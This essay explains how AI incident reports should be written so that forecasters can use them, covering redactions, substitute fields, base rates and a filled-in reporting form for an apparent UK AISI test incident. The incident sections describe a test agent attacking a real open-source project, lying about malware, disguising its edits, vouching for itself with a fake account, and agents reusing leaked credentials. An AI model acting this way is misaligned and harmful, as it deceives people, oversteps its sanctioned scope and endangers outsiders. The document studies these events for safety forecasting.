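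A redaction statement may also not cover what a company left out of its report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had no specific redactions to comment on. But the risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest.

An omission can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the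 private figures that one indicator implied 1.97.

A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Disclosing that seems unlikely to have helped a competitor.

### Which secrets matter to a forecast

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information would help attackers and some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Companies also have to protect people's privacy and think about lawsuits. Some of these reasons conflict with a forecaster's needs much more than others.

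A retrospective can leave out the method of an attack and still give forecasters most of what they need. They need to know that an agent used a familiar kind of flaw in a new place, and that a skilled person would have needed perhaps 40 hours, but not how to repeat the attack. Someone outside the company should see the method and confirm the grade, because companies may be tempted to call their models' work more original than it was. Once the software's maker has released a fix and users have had time to install it, the company can usually publish more.

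Privacy rarely requires withholding information a forecaster needs, either, because people's roles can replace their names, and a description of the target's defences can replace the victim's name.

Trade secrets are a much harder problem because budgets and training methods are often what a forecaster needs. If special training made an agent unusually good at teamwork, a forecaster needs to know that the training took place and roughly how much there was, in order to estimate how soon competitors will catch up. The forecaster can often manage without the details a competitor would want, such as how the training was done. Such secrets also lose value quickly when models improve this fast, so a company could promise to release the figures after a year.

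Sharing secrets with evaluators also gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the company's premises, as the investigators did at OpenAI, should reduce this risk without hiding anything from them.

Of the reasons for withholding information, legal exposure is the one forecasters should watch most closely. A company's lawyers may not want it to publish that staff saw a warning and restarted the tests, because a court could treat this as evidence of negligence. But forecasters need to know about those decisions to work out how much opportunity the agents had. The company can report the times and actions without commenting on fault. If it still cannot publish them, it should say that it withheld them for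 legal reasons and let an outside team see them.

### Safe substitutes

Most sensitive fields have a less precise version that a company can publish.

| Field | What the company may need to withhold | What it can publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Exact tokens and cost | A range, or a multiple of the largest budget a customer can buy |
| Flaw | How to exploit it | Its general kind, its novelty grade and whether a fix existed |
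| Model | Size and training methods | Its lead over the best public model, in months |
| Reasoning | Full transcripts | Short quotations, marked paraphrases and counts |
| Target | Its name | Its type of business and the defences the agent met |
| Staff decisions | Names and private messages | Roles, times and actions |

A wide range can still be useful. If a company reports that each run used between 10 million and 100 million tokens, a forecaster can take the geometric mean, about 32 million, and be off by a factor of at most 3.2. Without any figure, the forecaster might be off by a factor of a hundred.

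Wijk and colleagues' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets and used angle brackets where they were unsure what an agent had meant, so readers can tell which words came from an agent. They also replaced part of one agent's name with "[big]" because OpenAI considered the original confidential. That agent had a far larger budget and became a manager on the message board, so "[big]" probably preserves the most useful part of the name.

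### Unknown, withheld or not looked for

Some fields will still have no answer. If the writer leaves them blank, the forecaster has to guess why, and the possible reasons call for different responses. The Hugging Face investigation provides an example of each reason.

| Entry | Example | What a forecaster should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Why many agents' runs ended at about the same time early on July 12 | Allow for every plausible answer |
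| Withheld | The agents' exact budgets | Ask for a range, and consider whether the company had a reason to hide a particular answer |
| Not looked for | Whether the agents would have done more serious harm | Keep the earlier estimate, and do not count the lack of findings as reassurance |

An entry of "unknown" should also state who does not know. The investigators could not explain why so many runs ended on July 12, but someone at OpenAI may be able to.

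A withheld answer can be evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that a person did the hardest part of an attack, then learns that the company withheld the field on human help. If companies withhold this field in 40% of cases where a person did the hardest part, but in only 10% of cases where the agent worked alone, the likelihood ratio is four and the forecaster's probability should rise to 57%.

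If the company announced before the incident that it would withhold this field from every report, however, the forecast should stay at 25%. The company would have withheld the answer whether or not a person had helped, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Companies whose agents worked alone therefore have a reason to publish in advance a list of what they will withhold.

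## The complete form, filled in for the UK AI Security Institute's incident

The fields from the earlier sections fit into one form with 20 entries. AISI's July 2026 incident is a good case to try it on because AISI counted all its runs, published a first report a week after noticing the problem, and followed with a long study of the causes in October.

### What happened

AISI was testing how well seven AI models could attack computer networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the test compared an existing practice network with a new one, with 122 runs in total. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the seven models, describes the task as breaking into three connected simulated networks and retrieving a flag. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking to measure the models' maximum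 capability.

In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents took actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. (In a separate incident, which Anthropic found in its own records, Mythos 5 published a malicious package.)

Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. It searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that resembled its exercise, found an unrelated one, and submitted a change containing malicious code. When somebody warned publicly that the change was malware, the agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and used a second fake account to vouch for the code. The project's human maintainer rejected the change. AISI's timeline of this run, which Willison (2026) reproduces, covers 34.5 hours.

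AISI found out on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting harm, although a member of the public opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

### The form

A first report needs the eight fields marked with an asterisk, even if some answers are "unknown". A later version can add the other twelve.

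Most of the answers below come from AISI's August report and its October study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). "Unknown" means a reader cannot tell from those two documents. The novelty grades are estimates on the four-grade scale for exploits.

| Group | Field | Answer for AISI's incident | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Model* | Claude Mythos 5 in 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, five other models in 44 | Known |
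| | Availability | Mythos 5 released in June 2026, by invitation only | Known, but lead over the best public model unknown |
| | Set-up and instructions | Virtual machine with a command line and standard hacking tools; no rules about using the internet | Known |
| | Safeguards and network* | Developers' hacking filters off, internet on, isolation from AISI's other systems on and unbroken | Known |
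| | Budget | 34.5 hours for the main run | Tokens and cost unknown |
| Autonomy | Goal and target* | AISI set the exercise, but the agent chose to attack a real project | Known |
| | Human preparation | The practice networks and, in some runs, a faulty prompt | Known, but number of faulty runs unknown |
| | Human intervention* | Apparently none by AISI until it stopped all the runs | Estimated |
| | Number of agents | One in the main attack; later agents used accounts and files it had left online | Known, but number of later agents unknown |
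| Novelty and difficulty | Novelty | Ready-made malicious program (grade 1), in an attack tailored to the project (closest to grade 3) | Estimated |
| | Human hours | No figure | Unknown |
| | Target's defences | Human review, at what seems to be a small project with few downloads | Estimated |
| | Furthest point reached* | Malicious code submitted but refused; brief access to an outsider's isolated environment | Known |
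| Attempts | Comparable runs* | 122, including 43 with Mythos 5 | Known |
| | Runs in which it happened* | 10, with 19 actions | Known |
| | Search for missed cases | Automated scan and expert review of the full set, then a scan of older transcripts | Known, but miss rate unknown |
| Evidence | How it came to light* | General security alert, with no monitor built for the test | Known |
| | Cause | Reasoning biased towards finishing the task | Estimated |
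| | Outside checks | Separate analysis by Anthropic, and a review by METR | Known, but METR's findings still to come |
| | Omissions and updates | Names of the people, project and practice networks; new findings in October | Withheld |

Järviniemi and colleagues publish the agents' standing instructions, which include the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". The task listed several systems as off limits, but nobody had told the agents what they could not do on the internet. A forecaster should expect fewer attacks from the same model under clearer rules.

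The faulty prompt is harder to allow for. In some runs it led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the exercise within the permitted limits. AISI doubts this explains all the attacks, because agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. But the number of runs of each kind matters. If, for example, six of Mythos 5's nine cases had come from ten faulty runs, its rate would be 60% in those runs and 9% in the other 33.

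The novelty scale fits this incident awkwardly because the agent tried to exploit a person's trust instead of a software flaw. AISI calls the behaviour "new", which may be true for an agent that nobody had told to deceive anyone. But human attackers have long used fake contributors and malicious updates, so the method deserves a lower novelty grade than the headlines might suggest.

AISI also looked for missed cases outside the 122 runs, and had scanned around 40,000 older transcripts by early August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The scan would be more useful to forecasters if AISI also reported how many cases it found and what share of planted cases it could catch.

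The evidence that the attack happened is unusually good. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' activity broke its rules, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell. Both facts weigh against the possibility, which some commentators raised according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at both organisations read the unredacted transcripts, and AISI is sharing them with METR.

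### One rate for seven models

Agents attacked outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. This rate is an average across the models, weighted by how many runs AISI happened to give each one, so it does not describe any single model.

Anthropic reports that nine of the ten runs were Mythos 5's, so it is possible to separate the rates.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
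|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, it could have expected about 26 bad runs instead of ten. Without Mythos 5's runs, it would have seen one bad run in 79. A forecaster who applied the pooled rate of 8.2% to every model would underestimate Mythos 5's rate by a factor of about 2.6 and probably overestimate the other models' rates.

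The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the runs were independent and every model were equally likely to produce a bad one, at least nine of the ten bad runs would fall among Mythos 5's 43 only about once in 3,000 times.

However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's agent used an access token that another company's agent had left public. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one did, so the true intervals are probably wider than those in the table. Sol's results might have been better if AISI had tested it alone.

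The zero result for the other five models is weak evidence about any one of them. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate of up to about 30%.

Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would also be a mistake. It gives 15.6%, nearly twice the actual rate of bad runs, because one agent took most of the actions.

### What the October study added

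In August, AISI could not tell how far the agent understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this by replaying the main run from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They edited the agent's summary of its work so far, with up to 16 changes that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A simulator supplied the results of the agent's actions, so nothing it did could reach the real internet.

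After about four changes, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in all 25 replays that contained all 16 changes. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%). A company would normally put such an order in the agent's instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

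Given the replays, simple ignorance is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the same biased reasoning that Anthropic found in its own incident. For example, when asked whether the maintainer was real, the model cited dates in 2026 in 12% of its answers as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although 2026 was the correct year.

Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

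Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to test whether other models would do the same. Each began after the agent had supposedly failed several times, and each gave it a chance to attack an outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
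|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
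| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These rates measure propensity. A simulator determined what happened next, so a delivery does not show that the code would have fooled a real maintainer. The 60% for Mythos 5 is also not comparable with its 21% in July, because the simulated runs all started from repeated failure and the July figure counts any unsanctioned action, including much less serious ones.

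The last column is the most useful to a capability forecaster. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mainly objected to the attack, while GPT-5.5 mainly saw obstacles in the way. A more skilful model with GPT-5.5's attitude might attack. The rates did rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6 Astra, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. (Opus 4.8's rate is probably too low, because it ran out of memory in 153 of its 200 runs.)

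Newer Claude models look far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. AISI says its data cannot separate the two explanations.

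A second test of the same model suggests some caution is right. In the scenario Anthropic rebuilt in September, Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33% of runs, compared with 0.3% for malicious code here. The tests differ in which behavior was counted and how much pressure the model was under, but a forecaster who had seen only one would have a very different picture of the model.

GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem. Its 32% might be higher than its rate against people it believed were real, because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

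### A forecast with the form filled in, and with gaps

Consider this question: "Between January 1 and June 30, 2027, will an AI agent get malicious code accepted into an open-source project that belongs to someone else?" Three conditions make it possible to judge the answer:

- The agent runs on a model that anyone can download or buy access to.
- No person chooses the project, writes the code or corresponds with the maintainers, although a person may have asked for an attack.
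- The project, its hosting site or the model's developer confirms the case in writing by July 31, 2027.

The July attack would not have counted, because Mythos 5 was available only by invitation and the maintainer refused the code.

The probabilities below are invented to show the method. The forecaster considers two hypotheses, that the best agents in July 2026 were skilled at this kind of attack with their safeguards off, and that they were not.

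| Invented probability | If agents were skilled | If they were not |
|---|---|---|
| A serious attempt succeeds | 30% | 3% |
| A serious attempt gets as far as July's and then fails | 50% | 17% |
| The answer to the forecast question is yes | 60% | 10% |

Before reading about the incident, the forecaster gives "skilled" a 20% chance. The forecast is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, which is also 20%.

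With the form filled in, the forecaster knows of one serious attempt, in which an agent worked without human help until it had submitted the code, and then failed. This is 50/17, or about 2.9, times as likely if agents were skilled as if they were not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they were skilled rises from 20% to 42%, and the forecast of a successful attack rises to 31%. The forecast rises despite the failure because the agent got further than a weak one usually would.

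Suppose the forecaster has only a short description like the one in the AI Incident Database. It attributes 17 events to Mythos 5, with no known harm. Many of the events were attempts to manipulate developers into accepting malicious code. The description omits the number of runs and leaves unclear whether the 17 events were parts of one attack or 17 separate failed attacks. The reader would have to look up these details in AISI's full report, which the description links to.

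The forecaster treats these two possibilities as equally likely. A single attack would fail 70% of the time if agents were skilled and 97% of the time if they were not. Seventeen independent attacks would all fail about 0.2% of the time if agents were skilled and 60% of the time if they were not. Averaging the two possibilities gives 35% for skilled agents and 78% for unskilled ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, which lowers the forecast to 15%.

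| What the forecaster knows or assumes | Likelihood ratio | Chance that agents were skilled | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the incident | None | 20% | 20% |
| The filled-in form | 2.9 | 42% | 31% |
| The short description | 0.45 | 10% | 15% |
| The form, but wrongly assuming a public model with its safeguards on | 2.9 | 42% | 40% |
| The form, plus evidence that the work was easy | 1.06 | 21% | 21% |

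The same incident therefore raises a correctly calculated forecast by 11 points or lowers it by 5, depending on whether the forecaster knows how many attempts there were and how far they got.

The fourth row is for a reader who does not know about the safeguards or the invitation-only release. If an ordinary product had done this, customers would already have access to the skill, and the forecaster might put the chance of a "yes" from skilled agents at 80% instead of 60%, which would add 9 percentage points to the forecast.

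The last row concerns the field for human hours, which is empty in the real form. The likelihood ratio of 2.9 depends on the guess that an unskilled agent would rarely get as far as the July agent did, but writing a plausible change and opening a few accounts may be easy. If half of all serious attempts by unskilled agents got that far, including the 3% that succeed, then 47% would get that far and fail. The ratio would drop to about 1.06, and the forecast would hardly change. AISI could narrow the uncertainty about that share with little effort by getting estimates from a panel of developers.

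The October study changes this forecast less than its results might suggest, because the question includes attacks that a person asked for, and a criminal does not need a model that attacks strangers on its own initiative. If the question covered only attacks that nobody requested, the study would matter more than anything in the August report. The forecaster would then also have to estimate how often people use each model for difficult work with open internet access.

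Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Someone who already expected this should barely change their view of what agents are inclined to do, but could still learn something about the agents' skill from how convincing the attack was.

### A checklist for someone else's report

These questions are in roughly the order in which a bad answer should make a forecaster stop.

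1. Is this the latest version? Look for corrections, especially to the explanation of the cause.
2. Which model was it, and could the public use it?
3. Which safeguards were on, which were off and which failed? "In a test environment" does not answer this.
4. Who chose the target, and what did people do after the agent started? Distrust a single percentage.
5. How far did the attack get, and what stopped it? A filter, a careful person and a lack of skill are different answers.
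6. How many comparable runs were there for each model? If the report pools several models, try to separate them.
7. Could one run have influenced another? If so, treat the number of cases as smaller than it looks.
8. How did the writer look for other cases, and would that search have found them?
9. Would a much weaker agent have produced the same report? If it probably would have, leave the forecast where it is.
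10. Which answers are missing, and did the company decide to withhold them before or after it knew what they were?
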